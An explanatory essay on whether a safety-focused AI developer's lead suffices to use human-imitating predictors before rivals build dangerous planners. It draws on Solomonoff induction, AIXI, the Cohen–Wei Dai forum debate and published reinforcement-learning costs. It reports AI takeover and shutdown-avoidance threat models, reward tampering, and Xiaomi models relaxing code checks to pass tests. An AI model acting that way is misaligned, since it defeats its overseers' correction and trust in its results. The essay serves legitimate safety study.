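# The lead a safety-focused AI developer needs to use powerful prediction safely

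## Prediction, planning and the question of lead time

Prediction algorithms learn from data to forecast what comes next, such as the next word of a text, tomorrow's weather, or the next keystroke of a person at a computer. An algorithm that did this far better than people could be very useful, and some researchers think there are safe ways to use one. But the same algorithm is a large part of a more dangerous system, one that chooses its own actions to bring about a goal. A careful developer that builds the algorithm first therefore has to account for less careful developers who build it later.

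Suppose two AI projects both know how to build the same prediction algorithm. The careful project will use it only in a way it believes is safe. The reckless project will, as soon as it can, use it to search for actions that achieve a goal. If the careful project builds the algorithm first, will its lead last long enough for the safe use to make a difference? The AI safety researchers Michael Cohen and Wei Dai debated a version of this question online. The answer depends on how much time each project needs, and distinguishing two kinds of system helps show what takes the time. A *predictor* learns from data to forecast what comes next, and this kind of learning is called *induction*. A *planner* uses a predictor to choose actions that bring about a goal.

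### Prediction from data

Induction covers more than everyday forecasting. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that any problem of learning from experience can be recast as predicting how a sequence continues, and that only the predictions ultimately matter to someone who has to make decisions.

For example, a sensor on a shop door might record a 1 for each day the shop opens and a 0 for each day it stays shut. To forecast the next day's entry, a forecaster writes down three hypotheses and gives each a starting weight. After each day, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

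| Hypothesis | Weight at the start | After four open days | After five open days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop opens every day | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| The owner tosses a fair coin each morning | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The shop opens for four days, then shuts for good | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| *Forecast that the shop opens the next day* | *0.88* | *0.66* | *0.99* |

After four open days, the hypotheses "open every day" and "open for four days, then shut" fit the record equally well. Only their starting weights favour one over the other, so a general method of prediction needs a rule for setting those weights. It also needs a rule for choosing which hypotheses to include, since a forecaster who left out the true one might never correct the error.

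In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer to both problems, now called *Solomonoff induction*. It includes every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs. A program's weight is the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. For a program of *n* bits that chance is 2⁻ⁿ, so a ten-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter trace the inclusion of every hypothesis to Epicurus, who held that one should keep every theory consistent with the observations, and the weighting to William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest theory.

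In symbols, if μᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis *i* gives to the sequence *x* and w(i) is its starting weight, the mixture and its forecast for the next bit *b* are

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x), \qquad \xi(b\mid x)=\frac{\xi(xb)}{\xi(x)}.$$

The method's appeal is a guarantee that *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives in a few lines. A forecaster's loss on each bit is −log of the probability it gave to the bit that came. On any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis *i* by at most −log w(i), where w(i) is the hypothesis's initial weight in the mixture. With logarithms to base two, if a hypothesis has weight 1/1,024, the mixture's total loss is at most ten bits greater than that hypothesis's, however long the sequence.

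Nobody can run this algorithm, for a reason that goes back to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can calculate its forecast at each step and output a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence, even though the sequence is computable. A predictor that learns every computable pattern therefore cannot itself be computable. Developers could still aim at approximations, but Sterkenburg points out that more computing time does not reliably bring an approximation closer to the ideal forecast.

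Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about real systems from Solomonoff's ideal method. Rathmanner and Hutter think Solomonoff essentially solved the problem of induction. Sterkenburg is far more sceptical. He argues that the choice of general-purpose computer changes which programs count as short, and that with a suitable choice any working prediction method would count as an approximation of Solomonoff's. He also argues that the guarantee comes from giving every hypothesis some positive weight, not from favouring simplicity. Every method that runs on a real machine has built-in assumptions that suit some data but not other data.

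The two projects have exactly "the same prediction algorithm" only in the idealised version of the story. Real predictors differ in what they are good at. A careful project may need one that forecasts human behaviour well, which is not necessarily the one a reckless project would want for its planner.

### From predictor to planner

A predictor watches a sequence go by. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, takes Solomonoff's predictor and lets it act. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the setting as a series of cycles. In each one the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation together with a number, the reward. The agent's task is to collect as much total reward as it can over its lifetime. If the agent knew its environment, this would be a matter of checking every way of behaving and picking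 the best. It doesn't know the environment, so AIXI uses Solomonoff's weights over every environment that a program could produce:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\sum_{q} w(q)\,V(p,q).$$

Here *p* is a policy (a complete rule for what to do after any history), *q* is a possible environment, and V(p,q) is the total reward the policy would collect there. The predictor handles the sum, and the instruction to maximise makes the system a planner. Rathmanner and Hutter likewise say that optimal intelligence may be nothing more than optimal induction together with optimal decision making.

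The step from predictor to planner, then, can be written in one line, but carrying it out may take a lot of computation. AIXI, like the predictor inside it, is incomputable. Hutter's bounded version, which considers only programs up to length *l* that run within time *t*, needs computing time of the order of t·2ˡ, so each extra bit of program length doubles the time needed.

The shop example shows why the added line worries people. The predictor outputs 0.99 and does nothing more. A planner that gets one unit of reward for each 1 the sensor records would compare all its possible actions by the reward that would follow. It might advertise the shop, but it might also wedge the sensor so that it records a 1 every day, whether the shop opens or not. If the wedge produces 1s more reliably than the shopkeeper does, the maximisation selects the wedge.

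Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, extend this to AIXI. Suppose people reward the agent by pressing a key on a computer. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key somebody presses. Because that hypothesis is true, it will probably outweigh the others as evidence comes in. If some policy would then let the agent take over the world and permanently secure maximum reward, AIXI would find that policy and carry it out. This would not require malice or a carelessly worded task, because the designers cannot close every route to the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that, even before any takeover, the prospect of tampering with its reward later would give a capable agent reason to avoid being switched off and to hide its intentions.

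The argument depends on the assumptions that a takeover policy exists, that the agent is capable enough to find it, and that the agent gives weight to rewards far in the future. It also concerns an ideal agent that nobody can build, so how far it applies to the systems developers train is a separate question. Still, it shows that the danger comes from an open-ended search for whatever actions lead to the most reward.

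Solomonoff's formula contains no such search and does not compare the consequences of one forecast with those of another. This is the main reason to think that a predictor might be safe even if a planner built on it would not be. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a similar claim about one use of predictors, imitating people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that even very advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six published arguments to the contrary, most of which concern a subroutine that might arise inside the imitator. The safety of prediction is therefore contested, and even its defenders claim only that it is probable.

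Researchers have suggested several ways to get useful work from a predictor without an open-ended planner:

- *Imitate people.* The predictor learns from records of what people do at their work, and the system then outputs whatever a person would probably have done next.
- *Answer questions.* People ask the system for a forecast or an estimate, and they decide for themselves what to do about the answer.
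- *Plan under limits.* The system does search for rewarding actions, but its designers restrict how far ahead the rewards count and what its actions can affect.

Cohen and colleagues' design belongs under the last heading. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and it maximises reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. Its actions can affect the outside world only after the episode ends, so gaining power there would not increase its reward.

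Imitators act, as AIXI does, so the line between them should be drawn by how they select actions rather than by whether they act. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) proposes imitation, instead of reward maximisation, as the foundation of agency. Its agent applies Solomonoff's mixture to whole histories of actions and observations, and treats only the world's responses as evidence, not its own actions.

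### What counts as a lead

A *lead* is the time between one developer reaching a given capability and the next developer reaching it. Its length depends on whether one compares internal systems or released products. Suppose the careful project has a predictor working in its laboratory in December and sells access to it from March, while the reckless project gets an equally good one working in May and releases it in July. The lead is four months in released products and five months in internal systems. The internal lead is the one that matters for safety, because a project can build a planner from a predictor it has never released.

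Internal leads are hard to observe from outside, and a careful project may misjudge its own, believing it has a year when it has three months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the related point that states can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that existing assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong.

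An advantage in computing power is different again, since it is a ratio and not a length of time. The *compute ratio*, f, is the careful project's computing power divided by that of the strongest reckless project. It turns into time only under assumptions. If both projects start training the same algorithm on the same day, and computing power is the only thing that holds them back, a job that takes the reckless project T months takes the careful project T/f months, for a lead of

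$$T\left(1-\frac{1}{f}\right).$$

If T is twelve months, a ratio of 2 gives a lead of six months, and a ratio of 1.2 gives a lead of two months. The assumptions can fail in either direction. A project with less computing power may still be ahead because it had the idea earlier, and a project with more may be short of data or people. Computing power also still matters after training because it determines how many copies of a system a project can run.

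A careful project has to weigh its lead against the *safety tax*, meaning the extra time, extra computing power or lost performance that comes with building or using a system safely. A reckless project avoids this tax. The sealed-room agent, for example, needs the room, an operator and a human mentor who takes over for whole episodes, often at first and less often later. Its designers prove that it eventually collects reward at least as well as the mentor, but this guarantees only human-level performance. The agent also forgoes any plan whose benefits would come after the episode ends.

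When the tax uses up the lead, the result is *preemption*, in which the reckless project deploys a dangerous system before the careful project's safe system can make a difference. A safe system that works perfectly in one laboratory does not by itself stop a planner in another. To make a difference, it has to change what the reckless project is able or willing to do, or protect everyone else from the result.

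The careful project could conceivably pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up. In the extreme case, it would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete domination of the world. Such a project could prevent all rivals from catching up, which is what matters for preemption. Writers disagree about whether AI could give anyone this advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite some who think that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and others who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. They also warn that the fear of a rival gaining such an advantage could itself start a war, so a careful project that openly aims for one may provoke a race with its rivals.

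The whole question then compares two quantities: the time the safe use needs and the time rivals leave. Count both from the day the careful project has a working predictor. Let *s* be the time it needs to turn the predictor into a safe system that makes a difference. Let *L* be its lead over the reckless project in reaching the predictor, and *p* the further time the reckless project needs to turn its own predictor into a dangerous planner. The careful project avoids preemption only if

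$$s < L + p.$$

If a developer has a four-month lead and rivals then need two more months to build a planner, the developer has six months before rivals have one. A safe use of prediction that takes nine months would come three months too late. Shortening it to five months would leave a month to spare.

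## The argument that a safe project can be overtaken by a rival with the same predictor

In 2019 Michael Cohen posted *Just Imitate Humans?* on a forum for AI safety researchers. He asked whether developers could prevent dangerous AI by running large numbers of computer imitations of people, each working much faster than a person. In the comments, he and Wei Dai discussed at length whether imitation is safe, and then whether it would be ready in time, given that other developers would meanwhile be training planners.

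### A predictor trained on households

Cohen's plan starts with a group of people in a house with a computer. The computer shows them images, videos and sound files, and they respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes are the actions, and everything that appears between keystrokes is an observation. A predictor learns from this record to type in their place. The people take turns so that whoever is on duty is rested. Cohen wanted well-adjusted people who earnestly try to follow instructions, because an accurate imitation would behave as they do. He had in mind jobs for the imitations such as monitoring computers and individuals, writing code, earning money, managing other imitations, and phishing (tricking people into giving away access to their computers).

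In the original post, the developer records many interactions, picks the most probable account of how the household behaves, and stops updating it. In response to Wei Dai's questions, Cohen described a second version, in which the learning never stops and the people remain on call. He named it HSIFAUH, for "Humans Stepping In For An Uncertain HSIFAUH".

This version needs a rule for when to ask the people. The predictor keeps a weight on every program that might describe the household, just as the shop forecaster kept a weight on each hypothesis about the shop. Before each action, it calculates how much those weights would change, on average, if it saw what the people would do. If the expected change is above a threshold, ε, the people choose the action and the predictor updates its weights. Otherwise the system draws an action from its own forecast.

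Suppose an odd invoice arrives, and the predictor puts half its weight on a program that pays it and half on a program that refuses. The household's choice would show which program is right, giving the system one bit of information, so the system defers. If both programs gave the same probabilities of paying and refusing, the choice would not help tell them apart, and the system would act alone without knowing which program is correct.

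The rule comes with a guarantee. Write wᵢ for the current weight of program *i*, μᵢ for its forecast of the next action, and ξ for the weighted average of all the forecasts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures in bits how far one forecast is from another. The expected gain is then

$$G=\sum_i w_i\,D(\mu_i\,\|\,\xi).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the term for the true program can't exceed the total. If G is below ε, the divergence between the system's forecast and the truth is below ε/w, where w is the weight on the true program. With ε at 0.01, this bound is 0.02 bits if the true program has half the weight, but 100 bits if it has only a ten-thousandth. The guarantee is useful only once the true program has gained a fair share of the weight, which requires it to be among the hypotheses.

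Deferring also takes people's time. Cohen gave one action in a thousand as an example of how often people might step in. At that rate, a thousand copies running at human speed would keep one household busy around the clock, and running them ten times faster would require ten households. Cohen expected people to step in less often as the predictor learned.

Wei Dai pointed out that someone who steps in for one action in the middle of a programming job has not seen most of what the system did before. The predictor would therefore learn to imitate a person with amnesia working from notes, who programs less well than someone who remembers the earlier work. Cohen accepted this description and withdrew his earlier suggestion that the imitations could learn new skills from a textbook. He thought they could still do most of the other jobs, since a single action could be a large chunk of a program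 and the notes could be good.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), by Cohen and his co-authors, presents a later version of the deferral rule. The rule compares the programs that carry the most weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one program pays the invoice with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6, the system pays with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.3, and asks the people in charge with probability 0.1. The paper proves an upper limit on how likely the system is to cause any event that would have been unlikely if those people had stayed in charge throughout, and that requests for help rapidly become less frequent.

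How quickly the system's requests would become less frequent is disputed. One commenter imagined a large set of wrong programs, each making a mistake at only one decision, which is different for each program. The system would have to ask about every one of those decisions, and the number of requests could grow in inverse proportion to the true program's starting weight. Cohen thought real cases would require far fewer requests, though he agreed that his proven bound was no better than that. Depending on how quickly the requests decline, a project with rivals behind it could need supervision only briefly or indefinitely.

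### How many steps each project needs

Wei Dai asked Cohen to compare the imitator with a planner that had the same resources. If both try to phish the same person, the planner will do better. It models the target directly and can test messages on its model before sending any, while the imitator models a trainer who is guessing at the target.

Cohen agreed, but he thought the important question was instead whether a careful project could get imitators working at human level before reckless projects could train a planner capable of taking over the world.

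Cohen let *h* be the number of steps of experience an ideal predictor needs before it predicts people well. An imitator built on it can then do what people do. A planner also needs *h* steps, Cohen argued, because it can't take over a world full of people without predicting them. It then needs *d* more steps to become dangerous, so the careful project finishes at *h* and the reckless project at *h* + *d*. These figures are for the ideal systems, Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, and Cohen assumed that roughly the same relation would hold for practical approximations.

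At first he said that everything depended on whether *d* was much smaller than *h*, as he believed it was. When Wei Dai asked why, he withdrew the claim, saying that he had written too quickly and had counted *h* + *d* steps for the careful project as well.

His explanation is short, but it's possible to see why a small *d* might have looked important. If the careful project had to complete the extra steps while a rival became dangerous after only *h*, it would need a compute ratio above (h + d)/h just to draw level. A small *d* would make that easy. In fact the extra steps fall on the planner, so any *d* above zero counts in the careful project's favour. (Cohen's correction says that the careful project only has to get through *d* steps. He must have meant *h*, since the rest of his argument makes no sense otherwise.)

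That leaves the compute ratio, *f*. Cohen's revised claim was that the reckless project takes at least *f* times as long to reach a dangerous planner as the careful project takes to reach a working imitator. If the reckless project completes one unit of work a month, it is dangerous in month h + d. The careful project is ready in month h/f. The window between them is

$$W=(h+d)-\frac{h}{f}.$$

Neither man gave numbers for this, so these are invented for illustration. Let *h* be 10 months and *d* be 1 month. If the careful project has twice its rival's computing power, it finishes in month 5 and the rival in month 11, leaving a window of six months. If the two have equal computing power, the careful project finishes in month 10 and the window is one month.

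At f = 2, five of the six months come from computing power and one from the extra work of building a planner. In the earlier condition for avoiding preemption, L is 5 and p is 1. At f = 1, the whole window comes from *d*. Adding computers helps less and less. A ratio of 4 gives a window of eight and a half months, and the window stays below eleven months however large the ratio.

Cohen remarked that he only needed *d* to be above zero. That is enough to show which project arrives first when the careful project has at least as much computing power, but not that the gap is long enough to use. When *f* is close to 1, the size of *d* matters a great deal. Researchers have since measured the resources needed to turn trained predictors into agents.

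The step from experience to computing power also has a gap. The quantity *h* is measured in steps of experience, while *f* is a comparison of computers, and a project with twice the computers does not automatically get twice the data. Households type at human speed, whatever the hardware. If recording them takes eight months, the careful project in the example finishes in month 8 instead of month 5, and its window shrinks from six months to three. It could hire more households, but that would take money and organisation as well as computers. Cohen recognised that employing the people complicated his comparison. He expected the burden to fall by the time the imitators were doing useful work, but that would mainly reduce running costs and do little to help in the months before then.

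### Adding the safety tax

So far the careful project has only trained a predictor on people. Wei Dai asked whether it would also have to solve safety problems that its rival could ignore. Cohen thought there was at most one such problem, the possibility that the imitator would contain a dangerous planner of its own.

The post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a system that imitates people's decisions well has probably learned some planning process, because people plan. That process is unlikely to match theirs exactly. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the system learns a version of the same process with no such limit.

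The post's author commented under *Just Imitate Humans?* that superhuman planning may well be simpler to describe than human planning, so a learner that favours simple hypotheses could give it more weight. Cohen replied that such a hypothesis predicts attempts to take over the world. The household's record contains no such attempts, so the predictor would discard the hypothesis almost immediately.

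The author called this a very good argument but was not sure how decisive it was. He was thinking of a neural network, which might learn to plan in general before it learns the human restrictions on planning, and be dangerous in between. Cohen's reply works best for a predictor that weighs all its hypotheses from the start, but developers train neural networks by gradually adjusting one model. Cohen and Hutter have since argued that the danger is probably not real, but a careful project might want to check before it runs a million copies.

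Let *t* be the amount of extra work this takes, in the same units as *h*. The careful project now finishes in month (h + t)/f, and its rival preempts it if

$$f<\frac{h+t}{h+d}.$$

When *t* equals *d*, the two extra burdens cancel out, so any advantage in computing power is enough to arrive first. If *h* is 10 and *d* is 1, a tax of 4 units raises the required ratio to 14/11, or about 1.27, and a tax of 12 units raises it to 2.

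This formula assumes that computers can do the safety work. Some of it may take a fixed number of months instead, because people have to run tests, read the results and argue about them. If the careful project needs *s* months after its predictor is working, however many computers it has, the requirement becomes

$$f>\frac{h}{h+d-s}.$$

To stay ahead, the safe project needs about 1.45 times its rival's computing power if safety takes six extra units of computation, but more than 2 times its rival's if safety takes six extra months. If the safety work takes eleven months, no amount of computing power is enough.

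### A rival that needs less

Wei Dai objected mainly to the shared *h*. An imitator has to reproduce people in detail, whatever its job, because nobody knows which details of a human mind are safe to leave out. It may spend much of its capacity on typing errors, quirks and irrelevant memories. A planner models only what serves its goal, so it needs no model of people to play chess and only a coarse one to drive a car. To be dangerous, it might need to know little more about human values than that people don't share its goal and will try to stop it.

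Cohen answered that taking over the world, unlike playing chess, would require a planner to predict how people reason about strategy and what would make them suspicious, and to work out how to deceive them. He thought that an imitator and a dangerous planner both had to model this "smart part" of a person, and suggested that this might be the crux of the disagreement. The planner also has to predict what would happen under many plans that it never carries out, while the imitator only has to predict a few people in situations they actually face.

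Wei Dai granted the point about strategy for the sake of argument, though he still thought a planner might find a way to kill everyone without understanding people very well. He added that a safe imitator must get human values right as well as human reasoning. Cohen did not think moderate errors would be disastrous. He argued that a model of a person would have to be very bad to be wholly indifferent to human life, and that the operators could still reward or penalise the imitations.

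There is a little evidence from computer games. Wei Dai observed that systems trained by reward tend to reach human level in multiplayer games before imitators do, although both have to deal with human opponents. Cohen replied that such systems can model their opponents with little extra effort, by assuming that the other players will play as they do. A planner facing all of humanity could not make that assumption. His reply explains why the reward-trained systems do well, but it also confirms that a system can beat people at something without first learning to imitate them. The two men disagreed about whether this extends from games to taking over the world.

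Wei Dai's objection raises the lead the careful project needs. Suppose the planner can work with a rougher model of people, which takes h′ = 6 units instead of 10. With *d* still at 1, the rival becomes dangerous in month 7, so the careful project needs a compute ratio above 10/7, or about 1.43, to finish first. At f = 2 its window falls from six months to two. With equal computing power it finishes three months after the rival. Cohen's assurance that any *d* above zero is enough no longer holds, because the rival saves 4 units on *h* and *d* adds back only 1. A safety tax of 4 units would raise the required ratio to 14/7, or 2.

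His other objection, which Cohen simply called a good point, was about money. Planners for jobs that require little knowledge of people could be on sale long before a good imitator exists. The reckless project could spend the revenue on more computers, which would lower *f* during the race. Suppose its income lets it double its computing power at the end of month 3. It has then completed 3 of its 11 units and does the other 8 at two a month, finishing in month 7 instead of month 11. If it also needs only the rougher model of people, it has 4 units left at the end of month 3 and finishes in month 5, on the same day as a careful project that began with twice its computing power.

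The careful project could also try to sell something early, but it would not want to release an imitator that is not yet accurate enough to be safe, and imitating a household's typing habits is an expensive way to automate a job that involves no people. One commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* argued that an imitator can't do much better than the people it imitates, so if planners can, developers will have a strong incentive to abandon imitation. In a race, that incentive would make careful projects reckless.

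### How many imitators would be enough

If the careful project finishes first, it will have a system that can do roughly what a person does at a computer, and it must then stop everyone else from running a dangerous planner. Cohen's original post suggested that enough imitations might make worldwide coordination and preventive policing possible, or even a *singleton*, a single authority with no serious rivals. Wei Dai asked how many copies this would take and what they would do.

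Cohen offered three figures for *N*, the number of copies. He was fairly sure that 7 billion would be enough, since that would allow one watcher for every person on Earth. One watcher could probably monitor ten people, so some copies would be free for other work. He thought further discussion might convince him that 1,000 was enough. Even 10 might be enough if they could earn the money to pay for a rapidly growing number of further copies. He said he was not yet ready to defend a low number.

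How many copies the project can start with depends on which version of the system it builds. In the version that keeps learning, each copy needs a lot of computing power throughout. Cohen's naive estimate was that the careful project could run *f* copies and bring them to human level at about the time the reckless project takes over. With *f* = 2, the project could run two copies, but it would give up most of the window, because splitting the same computers between two copies makes each learn at the rival's pace, so they are ready in month 10 instead of month 5.

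The frozen version looks far better. Training a model generally takes much more computing power than running it, so once training is over the project can use all those computers to run copies. If the training computers can run 10,000 copies, the project passes the figure of 1,000 on the first day. Cohen also suggested ways to get some of this benefit while the system is still learning, such as updating the weights less and less often and shifting computing power from learning to running copies. The drawback of freezing is that the imitator no longer asks the household for help when it meets something unfamiliar.

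If the project starts with only 10 copies, it needs 6.6 doublings to reach 1,000. The table shows how quickly the number would have to double to get there before the window closes, using the same invented figures as before.

| Situation | Careful project ready | Rival dangerous | Window | Slowest doubling that reaches 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal computing power | Month 10 | Month 11 | 1 month | Every 5 days |
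| f = 2 | Month 5 | Month 11 | 6 months | Every 27 days |
| f = 2, rival needs only a rough model of people | Month 5 | Month 7 | 2 months | Every 9 days |
| f = 2, rival doubles its computing power after month 3 | Month 5 | Month 7 | 2 months | Every 9 days |
| f = 2, rival has both advantages | Month 5 | Month 5 | None | Impossible |

Even the most favourable row requires the copies to earn enough to double the project's capacity every four weeks. If doubling took six months, growing from 10 copies to 1,000 would take more than three years. Growing from 10 to 7 billion would take 29 doublings. Cohen accepted that somebody would have to estimate the growth rate, but said he had no opinion on it himself. On these figures, starting with ten copies and letting them pay for the rest looks hopeless unless the window is much longer than a few months. The careful project would do better to rely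 on the computers that become free when training ends.

Better copies could reduce the number needed. Wei Dai suggested giving the imitated people a separate predictor, which they could use to test the likely results of their actions. Cohen agreed that the household could have a second computer for this. The second predictor would offset some of the planner's advantage in the phishing example, but the project would have to train it too.

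Neither Wei Dai nor Cohen settled what the copies should do. Wei Dai doubted that the careful project could establish a stable worldwide authority without starting a war it might lose, and he worried that running such a system would corrupt the people in charge. Cohen thought that surveillance and easily provided rewards would make the imitations easy to control, an arrangement he called "a dictator's dream". He guessed that a few dozen people could work out the remaining details in a year. Wei Dai was sceptical, though no more than he was of other safety proposals, and thought the idea might be worth pursuing as one of several. A year is longer than any window in the table, so the group would have to start well before the predictor was finished.

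## How far a trained predictor is from a dangerous planner

Neither Cohen nor Wei Dai had measurements of *d*, the extra work that turns a predictor into a dangerous planner. Since then, developers have taken a similar step many times by turning programs that predict text into ones that carry out tasks, and some have published the resources they used.

### Two stages of training

A large language model starts out as a predictor. In *pretraining*, the developer shows it text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adjusts it to give more probability to the token that comes next. The measure of error is the same −log loss as in Solomonoff's method. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

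*Reinforcement learning* then trains the model on success at tasks. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek describes how it did this to V3. For each question in mathematics or programming, the model writes 16 answers and a program checks them. If rᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, the answer's *advantage* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The predictor therefore has to succeed occasionally before this method can make it succeed reliably, so a better predictor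 should need less reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps to produce a model called R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek showed it no worked solutions at this stage. The model began to write much longer answers, checking its work and trying other approaches.

To turn the model into an agent, developers also connect it to tools. A program runs the commands the model writes and adds the results to the model's text, and the reward depends on whether the task is done at the end. The electronics company Xiaomi describes such training in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and attempts averaged more than 100,000 tokens.

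Training on rewards also brings back the problem of the wedged shop sensor. When DeepSeek used a second model to judge how helpful answers were, the scores it gave rose while performance on programming problems fell. Xiaomi found that some of its models, under pressure to pass tests, changed settings specific to the evaluation or relaxed the checks in the code. Xiaomi added a grader that cancels the reward for any attempt it confirms relied on a leaked answer.

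### What the second stage costs

DeepSeek's final training runs for R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, where a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of these, and the rest went to R1 itself, a more readable and more general model, and to its training examples. Pretraining V3 had taken 2,664,000 hours on the same type of processor, so

$$\frac{d}{h}\approx\frac{147}{2664}\approx 5.5\%.$$

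At the rental price DeepSeek assumes, the extra work would cost $294,000, compared with $5.3 million for pretraining. On the 2,048 processors DeepSeek used for pretraining, it would take three days, after 54 days of pretraining.

This ratio compares computing time, whereas Cohen counted steps of experience. It also leaves out the research needed to find a method that works. DeepSeek experimented on a smaller model first, and its figures for V3 exclude earlier research. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on another language model, reports that everything after pretraining took about nine days. The developers had to run each stage several times with different settings because there is less theory to guide reinforcement learning.

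Release dates give some idea of how long the research takes. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason in this way, in September 2024 and the full version in December. It did not publish the details of its method. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, 2025), about four months after the preview and less than two months after the full version. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the December version of o1. V3 had come out about four weeks before R1. OpenAI may have had the method working internally long before the preview, so its lead in capability could have been longer than the release dates suggest.

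Developers have since spent more on the second stage relative to the first. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-pretraining budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost, and says that developers of open models generally spend too little on this stage. DeepSeek generated over 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 task prompts for this model.

xAI seems to have gone much further with Grok 4, launched in July 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company says it ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, using over ten times as much computing power as before. *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (Palazzolo) puts the figure at ten times the amount used for Grok 3. xAI did not publish how it split computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and "pretraining scale" might refer to the number of processors rather than the total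 computing power.

*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Digital Applied, reports a still higher ratio. It says Cursor, which makes a code editor, disclosed using more computing power on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model. The report is second-hand and gives no exact ratio.

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models, Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller one, Flash. We can estimate its pretraining costs from those of DeepSeek's V3, which took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens and uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token. Pro uses 42 billion and Flash 15 billion. If the cost per token is proportional to the parameters in use, Xiaomi spent roughly $12 million pretraining Pro on 30 trillion tokens and $7 million pretraining Flash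 on 48 trillion.

The last column below applies each ratio to the earlier example, where *h* is 10 months. With equal computing power, the careful project's whole window is *d*.

| Model | Second stage as a share of pretraining | Basis | Window if h is 10 months and f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 5.5% | Published GPU hours | 17 days |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Perhaps about 100% | xAI's description | Perhaps 10 months |
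| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Over 10% | Published statement | Over 1 month |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | Over 100% | Second-hand report | Over 10 months |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash (2026) | About 13% | Rough estimate | 1.3 months |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | About 21% | Rough estimate | 2.1 months |

The ratio has grown since R1, but very unevenly. Reinforcement learning may also take more time than a comparison of computing power suggests. The research organisation Epoch AI assumes that GPUs do useful work at 15–35% of their peak rate in pretraining and only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of calculations takes twice as many GPU hours in reinforcement learning.

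These figures show how much compute developers chose to use, whereas Cohen's *d* is the least a rival would need to get a dangerous planner. Developers do more reinforcement learning when it is worthwhile, so a rising ratio doesn't show that the minimum has risen. The compute needed for a given result may well be falling. xAI says it made its training six times more efficient for Grok 4. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports strong results on olympiad problems from a fairly small model trained on 338,000 examples and given only 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

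### A short step or a long one

R1 and the olympiad model suggest that anyone with a strong predictor is close to having an agent. If so, a safe predictor gives little protection by itself. The careful project can restrict its predictor to imitating people, but a rival with an equally good one needs only days or weeks to train it on rewards. DeepSeek published V3's weights (the trained values of its parameters), so other groups could start from those and skip the $5.3 million stage. In the condition s < L + p, *p* would be close to zero, and nearly all the careful project's time would have to come from its lead in building the predictor.

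Other evidence suggests that a trained predictor is still far from being a dangerous planner. AI industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) argue that major gains in ability now come from expanding reinforcement learning. Epoch AI says that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously could not do, however much computing they used when answering, though it also says that data on how this scales is limited.

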